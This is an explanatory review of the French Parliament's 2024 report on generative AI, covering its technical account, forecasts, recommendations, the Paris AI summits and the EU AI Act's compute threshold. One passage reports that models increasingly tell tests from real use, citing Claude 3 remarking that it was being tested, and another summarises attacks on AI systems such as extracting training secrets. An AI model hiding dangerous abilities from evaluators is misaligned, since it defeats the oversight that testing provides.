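# "ChatGPT, et après ?": the French Parliament's 2024 report on generative AI

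## How the report was made and what it says about the technology

*ChatGPT, et après ?* (2024), by Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, is a report to the French Parliament on generative artificial intelligence, software that produces text, images or sound on request. The title means roughly "After ChatGPT, what?". In about 380 pages, the authors explain how the technology works, weigh its effects on politics, the economy and culture, compare how governments regulate it, and make 18 recommendations. Five of these concern the world AI summit that France was to host in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

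"ChatGPT, et après ?" was written for OPECST, the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques ("the Office" from here on), whose members are 18 deputies from the National Assembly and 18 senators. Parliament created it in 1983 to inform its own debates on science. The Office can hold hearings, travel and publish, but its reports are not binding. On the day of the vote, its chairman, the senator Stéphane Piednoir, reminded members to aim for the widest possible scientific consensus and leave party positions to the two chambers, according to the minutes, OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). The report does not always follow this advice. For example, it calls the government's support for start-ups elitist and ill-suited, which is an opinion rather than a scientific finding.

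The request came from unusually high up. In July 2023, as the Office marked its fortieth anniversary, the bureaus of both houses, their governing bodies, jointly asked it to study the "new developments" in AI. New, that is, since the Office's first report on the subject, which the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot delivered in March 2017. They had called for an AI that was "controlled, useful and demystified", and made 15 proposals. Their timing was unlucky. Three months later researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design on which ChatGPT and its rivals rest. (Sabatou and colleagues date it to September 2017, but the paper came out in June.)

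In October 2023 the Office named four rapporteurs, the members who investigate a subject and write the report: Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement National; Patrick Chaize, a senator of the conservative Les Républicains; Corinne Narassiguin, a Socialist senator; and Huguette Tiegna, a deputy of President Macron's party, Renaissance. Tiegna lost her seat in July 2024, after Macron dissolved the Assembly, and could not sign the report because only sitting members may do so. As a result, no one from the president's camp signed "ChatGPT, et après ?", which harshly criticizes his AI policy.

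The rapporteurs held hearings in Paris and travelled to San Francisco, Stanford, New York and The Hague. In New York they met Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI at Meta, whose doubts about language models clearly influenced their text. They also heard Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety and who is much more worried about AI than LeCun. In California they visited the chipmaker Nvidia and met French engineers who had left for America. The Office adopted the report unanimously on 28 November 2024, though only ten of its 36 members, three deputies and seven senators, were present. Before voting in favour, one of the ten, Daniel Salmon, said that the wording of the first recommendation might seem to sweep the risks of AI under the carpet.

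### The account of the technology

The rapporteurs divide AI into two families. Symbolic AI, which flourished from the 1960s to the 1980s, deduces conclusions from rules written by people. A typical example is the expert system, which has a base of facts, a base of "if this, then that" rules, and an inference engine that applies the rules to the facts to derive new ones. The report's example is MYCIN, which Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections. It would recommend penicillin, for instance, if the infection was bacterial and the bacterium was a streptococcus. Such systems can handle a narrow field but become unmanageable when the rules multiply or the field keeps changing.

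Connectionist AI extracts patterns from data instead of following written rules. The simplest case is a linear classifier. To tell roses from daisies, it takes a few numbers describing each flower (petals, stem length, thorns or none), multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and classifies the flower as a rose if the sum passes a threshold. It learns the weights from labelled examples. An artificial neuron computes the same kind of sum and passes the result through a non-linear "activation function". A neural network arranges many neurons in layers, each feeding the next, and deep learning uses networks with several layers.

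Sabatou and colleagues call the universal approximation theorem the cornerstone of this approach, but they give it too much weight. George Cybenko proved a first version in 1989, and Kurt Hornik's team proved a broader one the same year. They showed that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't provide a method for finding them or guarantee that a network that fits its training examples will be right about new ones.

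The report is also a little inconsistent in how it separates the two families. It classes IBM's alignment models, used for machine translation in the 1990s, as symbolic AI, although these were statistical models that learned from bodies of translated text. It also takes the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" as proof that symbolic AI understands nothing. In this 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a manual. Philosophers still dispute what it shows, and Searle aimed it at all computer programs, so it does not distinguish between the two families.

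The Transformer belongs to the connectionist family and is built around attention. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Attention then adjusts each vector to its context. The network computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query by the keys of the tokens available to it, rescales the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to mix the values. The result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. In "the lawyer returned the file because it was incomplete", a well-trained network can give "file" a heavy weight when it updates the vector for "it". Training needs no human labels at this stage because the network learns to predict the next token of existing text,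 using its errors to adjust its parameters.

Training of this kind produces a foundation model, such as GPT-4. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples, adjust its behaviour (a step called alignment) and build a product around it. The product, such as ChatGPT, is an AI system. Chaize told his colleagues to remember the difference between model and system when they considered regulation, because EU law attaches separate duties to each. The rapporteurs themselves confuse the two in a sentence that describes ChatGPT both as a large language model and as something OpenAI made from one.

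The rapporteurs describe an AI value chain of about ten stages, in which the model and the system come late. The chain starts with energy and raw materials, above all silicon, followed by chip design, the lithography machines that etch the circuits, and the finished processors. Next comes infrastructure, which includes the collection and cleaning of data, data centres, cloud computing and supercomputers. Companies then design, train and fine-tune the models, and applications bring them to users. In the same passage, the rapporteurs wrongly say that Nvidia will need revenue of 600 billion dollars to recover its investment. Nvidia sells the processors, so the companies that buy them, and the wider AI industry, have to earn that money back.

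### The forecasts, sixteen months later

The rapporteurs expected AI systems to become multimodal, more autonomous and more frugal, and to become the main way people access digital services. They also expected the systems to get better at logic by combining neural networks with symbolic methods and with models of the physical world. The Office held a public hearing on 2 April 2026, "Où va l'IA ?" ("Where is AI going?"), which offers a check on these predictions. Sabatou and Narassiguin led it; Chaize could not attend. According to the minutes, OPECST's *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA ? »* (2026), Piednoir said at the start that the report had predicted some of the changes now visible and that others were coming faster than the Office had imagined. The witnesses were researchers, officials and representatives of French associations. None came from the American companies that build the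 strongest models, so they were assessing those companies' work from outside.

Progress in multimodal systems, which take in and produce several kinds of data, was a safe prediction. OpenAI's GPT-4o already handled speech and images in 2024, and the rapporteurs thought the problem was nearly solved. At the hearing, Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris laboratory Kyutai, described "phenomenal" progress in speech within a year, video that users could steer with text or sound, and large numbers of synthetic songs on streaming services.

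The report was right that AI was moving towards agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. It gives the example of a customer's annual bill. Asked whether Madame Dupont has paid, an ordinary language model answers yes or no, while an agent also updates the files, sends an email and books an appointment. The report also describes Computer Use, which Anthropic released in October 2024 and which lets a model operate a personal computer by reading screenshots, clicking on buttons and typing. By April 2026, the witnesses' main example was programming. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, of the national computing institute Inria, said some senior developers hardly wrote any code themselves and no longer had time to reread what the AI produced. Arthur Grimonpont, of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French safety organisation, said the length of task that a model could complete with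 reasonable reliability had grown from a few minutes to several hours in two years.

The rapporteurs only partly recognised the importance of reasoning models. They correctly identified logic as the weak point, citing a riddle in which Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, but the language models of 2024 mostly said four. Sabatou and colleagues looked for a remedy in "Trees of Thoughts", a way of prompting a model to work through a problem in separate steps, and in prompt writing more generally. The remedy that worked was training models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to OPECST's programme for the hearing, *Où va l'IA ?* (2026), these chains of thought gave language models logical abilities and let them correct their own errors. OpenAI had released its first such model,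 o1, in September 2024, two months before the vote. The report's section on agents lists it as "GPT-4o1" among products that might lead to agent services. In the same section, the rapporteurs borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, but describe them as one for processing information and one for taking decisions. Kahneman's contrast is between fast intuition and slow deliberation, which fits reasoning models far better than agents.

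Gerbeau said that AI had gone from the level of a student to that of a researcher in mathematics within a year, and that colleagues now obtained proofs in hours that would have taken them weeks. Grimonpont remarked that nobody talked any longer about the art of the prompt, which everyone had been discussing two years earlier.

Two of the experts present would not call this reasoning. Raja Chatila, a roboticist on the Office's scientific council, called it an illusion of reasoning. Laurent Simon, a computer scientist at Bordeaux, compared the chain of thought to a novel in which a character spells out his thoughts, and pointed out that a faulty chain can lead to a correct answer and a sound one to a false answer. That is a good reason not to treat the written steps as a proof, but it doesn't undermine the theorems.

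Simon's proposal is close to the hybrids that the rapporteurs had hoped for. A language model translates a precise question into a formal language, the user checks the translation, a proven algorithm derives the answer, and the language model puts it back into words. If the model writes its own algorithm, formal methods are used to test it, and it goes back to the model if they reveal a fault. The philosopher Daniel Andler, also on the scientific council, was unconvinced. He saw the proposal as a return to the old hope of symbolic AI, which still depended on solving the problems that had defeated it fifty years ago. Simon had already conceded part of this point, saying that nobody can formalise the whole world and that the method suits sharply defined questions, such as how drugs interact. Jean Ponce, a specialist in computer vision, added that much of what people ask for, such as a translation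 or a picture, cannot be proved true. Hybrids already exist in mathematics, however. Gerbeau cited the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, who combine AI with proof assistants, programs that check every step of an argument. There, the neural network makes proposals and a separate logic program checks them, whereas the rapporteurs had imagined a single approach that would connect words to their meanings.

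World models are harder to judge. A world model learns from sensory data to predict what will happen in a system's surroundings, such as how a stone falls or what follows if a robot turns left. LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build them. Ponce, who has worked on world models with LeCun, explained that LeCun's design predicts an abstract representation of the data and ignores superfluous detail. The rapporteurs wrote that the field was moving slowly but might speed up. Ponce reported interesting results on fairly simple robot tasks, but said that existing models were trained mostly to simulate motion and that planning was still a step away.

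The prediction that AI would become frugal was as much a hope as a forecast, and it has not come true for the largest models. Pérez told OPECST that, given current investment in data centres, these models were not on a frugal path. Reasoning requires more computation still, because the model writes pages that the user never sees. Sabatou asked, teasingly, whether frugal AI was just an excuse for Europe's smaller budgets. The researchers said no, and their better argument was that a robot or a car needs a small model on board. Simon explained that training a model to handle natural language takes vast amounts of text and cannot be frugal, but developers can then distil it, using the large model to train a smaller one for a single trade. An Inria team has also found algorithms for robotics that could run on ordinary processors at a hundredth of the cost.

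The report also forecast that AI would become the "backbone" from which people control their computers, absorbing the browser, the search engine and office software. Many people now start from a chatbot. Alexis Bacot, of the economy ministry, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. But only 26 per cent of small and medium-sized French firms used AI in 2025, and no witness said it had displaced the older software. Simon expected machines to compose web pages afresh for each reader, but said this was still to come.

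### The eighteen recommendations

The rapporteurs address the first five recommendations to the organisers of the Paris summit and the rest to French policymakers. The numbers in brackets are the report's own.

- The summit: recognise a cross-cutting approach to AI and give up an exclusive focus on risk (1); place world governance under one organisation, the UN (2); begin a global, multidimensional regulation inspired by the EU and the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies (3); announce a European cooperation programme (4); involve Parliament in the preparations (5).
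- Industry and government: a self-sufficient French or European industry along the whole value chain (6); a public policy with objectives, means and evaluation (7); steering at the highest level (8); mobilisation of everyone working on AI in France (12).
- Training and work: AI training from school to the general public (9); support for workers as AI spreads (10); a national dialogue between unions, employers and the state (11).
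- Research and standards: renewal of Confiance.ai, a programme on trustworthy AI for industry (13); support for public research across varied technologies (14); a stronger French hand in technical standards (15).
- Culture and law: sovereign control of French cultural data, and French-language datasets (16); reform of copyright and other intellectual property (17).
- Follow-up: regular monitoring and evaluation of the government's AI policy by OPECST (18).

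The deputies Philippe Pradal and Stéphane Rambaud had already proposed the last idea, that the Office keep permanent watch on AI, in a February 2024 report for the Assembly's law committee. There is no sign that the government or either house has since given the Office that task. The Office may study AI whenever it likes, and Piednoir presented the April 2026 hearing as its own decision, made necessary by the speed of events. He cited no mandate. The hearing did not amount to an evaluation either, since officials from the economy ministry and Inria described the programmes they run and no member asked them to compare results with targets. The evaluation that Gerbeau mentioned to the Office was a November 2025 report by the Cour des comptes, the state's audit court, on the schemes that Inria steers.

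## General AI, existential risk and the agenda of the Paris summit

The first recommendation, that summits should give up their exclusive focus on risk, depends on an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sabatou and colleagues define AGI as a system able to do any human cognitive task, and the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses people in all their abilities. For existential risk they use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: the destruction of life on Earth, or a drastic and irreversible loss of its potential. They argue that AGI is possible but not at all certain, that the singularity is less likely, and that an existential catastrophe is less likely still. Because existing AI systems already do harm, Sabatou and colleagues want the Paris summit and its successors to deal mainly with that harm.

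The step from AGI to the singularity holds by definition, because a system cannot surpass people at everything unless it can do everything they do. The step from the singularity to catastrophe needs a further assumption, that only an AI superior to people in every respect could cause one. In that case:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(singularity, given AGI) × P(catastrophe, given the singularity)

The rapporteurs neither state nor defend this assumption. A system that could not write a decent novel would fall short of the singularity, but it might still help someone design a pathogen that kills on a vast scale. Bostrom's definition also covers outcomes in which nobody dies, such as a permanent dictatorship that AI keeps in power. If such cases are included, catastrophe could be more likely than the singularity.

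Even if the ordering is right, it doesn't show how large the probabilities are. Probabilities of 90, 80 and 70 per cent fit it as well as 3, 2 and 1 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 50 per cent chance, the singularity a 40 per cent chance if AGI arrives, and catastrophe a 10 per cent chance if the singularity follows. The chance of all three is then 2 per cent, a risk of catastrophe that no government would accept from a nuclear power station.

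There are decent reasons to address present harms first. Officials can measure fraud, a two-day summit has limited time, and rules for today's systems may build the institutions that stronger ones will need. But the rapporteurs mostly argue that present harms are "real and certain" while existential risk is very uncertain, and an uncertain harm can still deserve priority if it is large enough and leaves little time to react. They fairly present the objection that, because nobody in 2017 imagined what ChatGPT would do in 2024, it is prudent to prepare for abilities that may never come. They reply only that this view still presupposes an existential risk and that some people find it too cautious. But the view presupposes only that the risk is possible, which the rapporteurs accept.

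Narassiguin was more tentative on the day of the vote. The deputy Joël Bruneau asked whether an AI that might one day command itself was still a tool. According to OPECST's minutes, she answered that it was a tool today and that other risks were more urgent, but that the question would arise again if general AI were developed.

### Scaling laws and the expected plateau

The report contains two estimates of how likely AGI is. In the pages on scaling laws, the rapporteurs write that these laws make it "assez probable" (fairly likely). In recommendation 9, they call it "peu probable" (unlikely) for the time being. The two estimates are compatible if AGI is likely eventually but not soon. However, the rapporteurs give no dates, and a policy on AGI depends heavily on when they expect it.

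Sabatou and colleagues describe scaling laws as the claim that more computing power and more data mechanically produce better models. The research they cite is more precise. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the errors that language models make when they predict the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of scaling removes. The team estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, so halving both of the terms that shrink with scale takes roughly 8 times the parameters and 12 times the data. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises about 90-fold. Returns are therefore predictable but diminish steeply. The formula does not show which abilities a model with a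 given error will have. The rapporteurs call the scaling laws a mere conjecture, which is fair for the claim that scaling will lead to AGI but too dismissive of the measured curve.

The rapporteurs thought that AI might soon reach a plateau. LeCun and the American researchers Gary Marcus and Oren Etzioni had warned of one for years, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said in 2024 that models were hitting a ceiling. The news site The Information also reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved much less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had. The French computer scientist Gérard Berry compared AGI to the perfect storage of electricity, which people keep hoping for and never get. The rapporteurs took Orion for GPT-5, but OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. They also mistakenly listed Jarvis, a Google project for operating a web browser, among OpenAI's models.

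The disappointment with Orion was real. Enlarging the first stage of training alone was bringing smaller visible gains, and OpenAI responded by training models to reason at length. Sabatou had told the Office that the apparent slowdown might not be real, thanks to better architectures and algorithms, which was a better forecast than the report's own. There was no plateau in the two years after the vote. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose work on scaling the rapporteurs cite, found in September 2026 that the best score on its index of many benchmarks had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November a new model beat that trend.

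LeCun had told the rapporteurs that AI lacked common sense, an understanding of time and the physical world, complex planning, and the ability to act autonomously on goals of its own. Software agents now plan and carry out work lasting hours, so his points about planning and autonomy are out of date. The physical world remains difficult for AI, as the roboticists' evidence to the Office in April 2026 suggested.

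In the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, Bengio and about a hundred other experts were more careful about the future than either side. They described continuing gains, especially in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, and considered a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration all plausible up to 2030. They also warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could more easily go unnoticed. Sabatou and colleagues had cited an early case from 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 remarked during a test, unprompted, that someone seemed to be testing it. They treated the remark as a possible sign that the model was reflecting on its own thought, and missed the practical problem for anyone who relies on tests.

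"ChatGPT, et après ?" overrates the models of its day on one point, putting GPT-4 at the level of a research mathematician. That description fits the models of 2026 much better. The report makes the comparison because Dan Hendrycks, who created a test called MATH, had said that GPT-4 was about as good at mathematics as he was. But Hendrycks is an AI researcher, and his test consists of problems from school competitions.

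### Three camps

The rapporteurs sort opinion on AGI into three camps. "Techno-pessimists", led by Bostrom and Elon Musk, are certain that AI poses an existential risk and want either a moratorium or transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human beings. "Moderate pessimists", led by Bengio, do not know whether AGI will come but want precautions. "Techno-optimists" such as LeCun think AGI is out of reach with current methods and prefer to deal with tangible problems.

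The rapporteurs classed two of the people they heard as techno-pessimists: the essayist Laurent Alexandre and Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a French organisation that works on managing AI risk. Campos told them that AI would probably cause his death, but he was also optimistic about its short-term benefits. SaferAI rates companies' risk management and helps to write technical standards, which is the kind of prevention the rapporteurs attribute to the moderates. They seem to have classified Campos by how worried he was, but Bengio by what he proposed. Alexandre has little in common with Campos beyond expecting very powerful AI. He thought that humanity would most probably enhance its own brains to keep pace with it.

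Recommendation 9, on training, includes a call for France to promote a "rather optimistic" view of AI like LeCun's. This is an odd request from a scientific office, because LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, and both of them are far more worried than he is. Narassiguin cited the 2024 Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry as evidence of AI's importance to science. Hinton, one of the physics laureates, had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, but he does not appear in any of the three camps. Schools can, without taking LeCun's side, teach pupils how a language model works, which is what the rapporteurs mean by "demystifying" AI.

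### The moratorium and transhumanism

Sabatou and colleagues go further and argue that the call for a moratorium and the transhumanist project belong together, and that the choice between them is a trap that leads to transhumanism. Their main evidence is Musk, who signed the best-known call for a pause in March 2023 while preparing an AI company of his own. He also owns Neuralink, which makes brain implants that he says will let people keep up with AI. The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia told them that technology magnates play up the danger of AI in order to sell a remedy. Alexandre pointed them to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, where he found the same motives.

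The claim has some basis in history, but it is not an accurate account of the people who want a pause. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and several early writers on existential risk came from the same circles. But the rapporteurs name Bengio among the signatories of the 2023 letter, alongside the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and four pages later they present him as a model of moderation. Bengio was not selling implants, and asking for a pause does not commit anyone to enhancing human beings. Even if every signatory were a hypocrite, the case for a pause would still need an answer.

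They also misdescribe what the signatories wanted. The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It expressly exempted other AI development, so it was not a call for a moratorium on AI research. The rapporteurs are also wrong to write that Stephen Hawking called for such a moratorium in 2014. In the newspaper article they cite elsewhere, he and three colleagues complained that too little serious research was being done on the risks.

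The passage on Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the singularity, has more mistakes. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, not a singularity between 2030 and 2045, as the rapporteurs report. They also say that he ran Singularity University and then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which they place at the University of Berkeley. He co-founded Singularity University, which teaches business people about new technology. MIRI is an independent charity in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky started with two backers in 2000. Kurzweil sat on its board for a time but never led it. The mix-up matters because the two men disagree about almost everything at issue here. Kurzweil publicly opposed the 2023 letter because he found its threshold too vague, and he stressed what AI could do for medicine. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was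 far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt.

Narassiguin gave the Office a better argument, that a moratorium was "totally illusory" because any company on the planet can invest in AI. Enforcement would certainly be hard, but few companies can train the strongest models. At the same meeting, Sabatou reported that Musk's xAI had a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia processors, while Jean-Zay, the French public machine, would have 1,456 of that type once enlarged. Pausing work on the strongest models would need agreement among a handful of companies and the governments with authority over them, which would be difficult but would not require policing every company on the planet.

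### The nearer risks

The report's chapter on misuse begins with disinformation. Its heading is "disinformation squared", because generative AI lets people produce lies faster and in greater numbers than before. The rapporteurs cite the World Economic Forum, which ranked disinformation as the world's worst short-term risk in 2024, and a study of 136,000 fact-checks that found a surge of AI-made fakes from spring 2023. Neither source measures how many voters fakes have swayed, and the rapporteurs offer no evidence on that. They mention watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-made content, as a remedy, but Narassiguin said these were still difficult to apply.

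For other abuses, the report uses a classification by Google researchers, which includes impersonation, sexual images of real people, forged documents and scams written for a particular victim. Most of these need no advanced AI, so a summit devoted only to the most powerful future models would not have addressed them.

The report's discussion of cyberattacks relies on a guide that Anssi, the French cybersecurity agency, published in April 2024. The guide deals mainly with attacks on AI systems. Staff may paste confidential data into a public chatbot. An attacker may extract secrets from a model's training data, steal its parameters, or use a chatbot connected to a company's email to get into the rest of the network. Anssi advises developers to analyse the risks before training, secure the training data, and limit how much they use AI to write critical code. The last recommendation has become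 harder to follow as developers leave more of their programming to AI.

### What the rapporteurs wanted from the summit

In Recommendation 1, the rapporteurs ask France to have the summit recognise a cross-cutting approach to AI in its final declaration. The organisers had already chosen five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, culture, trustworthy AI, and world governance. The rapporteurs welcomed these but wanted education added alongside culture, and digital sovereignty alongside the public interest.

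The demand to give up an approach "exclusively" concerned with risk misrepresents the earlier summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the rapporteurs themselves list highlighting the benefits of AI among its five aims. In Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. The rapporteurs also write that the Bletchley declaration recognised existential risks to humanity, but its wording was "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is close to existential risk but less severe.

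At the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies had promised to adopt safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and to publish them by the time of the Paris summit. Sabatou and colleagues mention the promise but not the deadline, and none of their five recommendations for Paris calls for checking whether the companies had kept it. Senator Salmon's worry about sweeping risks under the carpet seems most justified here. Piednoir replied that a cross-cutting approach would bring out the benefits of AI without neglecting its risks, which were real. The recommendation itself is less balanced, because its wording is that existential risk should not take up too much room, with no minimum set.

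Recommendation 5 would have put one deputy and one senator on the summit's steering committee, to give it more democratic legitimacy. The recommendation came only ten weeks before the summit, and there is no sign that the government acted on it. President Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot, led the preparations.

The organisers kept their five themes for the February 2025 summit, though they added "innovation" to culture and left education and sovereignty out of the titles. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It covered access, work, energy use, market concentration and linguistic diversity, and dealt with safety briefly, mostly by commending the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The statement was broadly the cross-cutting declaration the rapporteurs had wanted, though the agenda was settled before they reported.

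The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to discuss opportunity rather than safety, and attacked excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on world governance and did too little on national security. Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the summit a missed opportunity, because AI was advancing faster than the leaders' response to its risks. Safety lost ground as the agenda widened, though it did not have to, since a two-day summit with five themes has room for a review of the Seoul promises.

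### From the summit to the Paris Call

France joined the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, before it had an institute of its own. Ten days before the summit, the government created INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. It brings together existing bodies, including Anssi and Inria, under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry.

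In 2026, French diplomacy shifted its focus back towards the most advanced AI models. AI was on the agenda when France hosted the G7 at Evian, and the UN Security Council met to discuss it on 23 September. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents the French foreign minister's account of the Council's unprecedented work on AI. On 9 November, Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

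Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the most capable ones, and for managing their risks. It lists cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and the dangers of growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training. Governments promise to protect whistleblowers, and all sides promise to share warnings of serious incidents. The declaration does not cover work, culture, education or sovereignty, the subjects of the cross-cutting approach. Its stated priorities include loss of control, which the rapporteurs had wanted to keep in the background.

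Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first countries to sign, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's list, a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, which had turned down the 2025 statement. It names nine companies rather than the Canadian version's ten, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" among the urgent tasks, while the Canadian version does not.

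The main weakness of the Paris Call is that little in it is binding. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines and no level of risk at which a company must stop. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA thought it was too weak. SaferAI, whose representative the rapporteurs had placed among the techno-pessimists, endorsed it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless took part in the discussions.

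INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as being far behind the United States and China in building models but hoping that its safety expertise will give it some influence.

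## The EU AI Act and a single world body for AI

The AI Act is a European Union regulation of 13 June 2024 on the sale and use of artificial intelligence. Sabatou and colleagues read it as two laws combined. The older part, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, regulates what people do with AI. The newer part regulates the most versatile models themselves, whatever their use. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments added this part before settling the text in December 2023. This reading is right, and it explains much of the disagreement among the people the rapporteurs heard, because the critics mostly had the rules on models in mind.

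### Rules for uses and rules for models

The 2021 rules sort uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans a few outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions at work. "ChatGPT, et après ?" also lists facial recognition as banned, which overstates the ban. The Act forbids companies to build face databases by scraping images indiscriminately and, with exceptions, forbids the police to identify people in real time in public places. High-risk uses, which include marking exams, sorting job applications, border control and the administration of justice, are lawful but carry the heaviest duties. The Commission may change the list of high-risk uses. For chatbots, which pose a limited risk, the main duty is to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

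This approach owes much to an expert group that the Commission appointed in 2018 to define trustworthy AI. The group said that AI had to be lawful, ethical and robust, all three at once, and then set seven more detailed requirements. The rapporteurs misreport this as a list of ten qualities, of which a system needs at least three.

The rules on models cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. The rapporteurs never set out these duties in their chapter on the Act. They again mix up models and systems, saying that the minimum duties for all general-purpose models are in Article 50, which is about systems and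 contains the duties to identify chatbots and label deepfakes.

Providers of models that present a "systemic risk" have four more duties. They must test each model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would; assess and reduce the risks it poses at European level; record and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. A model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, or if the Commission decides that its impact is equivalent. The Commission can act on its own initiative or on a warning from its scientific panel, and it weighs seven criteria, including the size of the model, the results of capability tests and the number of users.

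### The arithmetic of the threshold

The rapporteurs describe this threshold as 10^25 operations *per second*, but the Act counts the total number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP), not the speed of the machine (FLOPS). No computer in the world comes near 10^25 operations per second. Sabatou told the Office that the French supercomputer Jean-Zay would reach 125.9 petaflops, or about 1.26 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed it would need two and a half years to perform 10^25 operations, although AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which runs much faster.

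A simple formula estimates the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in the scaling law. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* shows where the six comes from. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to correct the parameters takes about four more.

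"ChatGPT, et après ?" applies the formula to Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and gives it 15 billion training tokens. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), puts the figure at about 15 trillion. The rapporteurs probably stumbled over the translation, since an English trillion is a French *billion*, a thousand times a *milliard*. With the right number, the sum is:

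6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

This also appears to be the result printed in the report, although the rapporteurs' inputs would give 7.2 × 10^20. They conclude that the model falls "just below" the threshold, but it is about 14 times below. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta had released four months before the vote, would have made a better example. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

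The rapporteurs also compare the Act with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than two months after the report was published.

### The witnesses

Yoshua Bengio objected to the threshold itself. He told the rapporteurs that models would eventually need much less computation for much more impressive results, so a fixed number would miss them. A month after the vote, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model consistent with his prediction. The model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet it competed with the best American models. Van der Geest's *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025) treats DeepSeek as a warning against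 relying mainly on compute.

Distilling small models from large ones makes the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. Epoch AI objects that the rules typically count only the smaller model's training. The AI Act does a little better, because its preamble also counts the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, but it does not mention the larger model's training.

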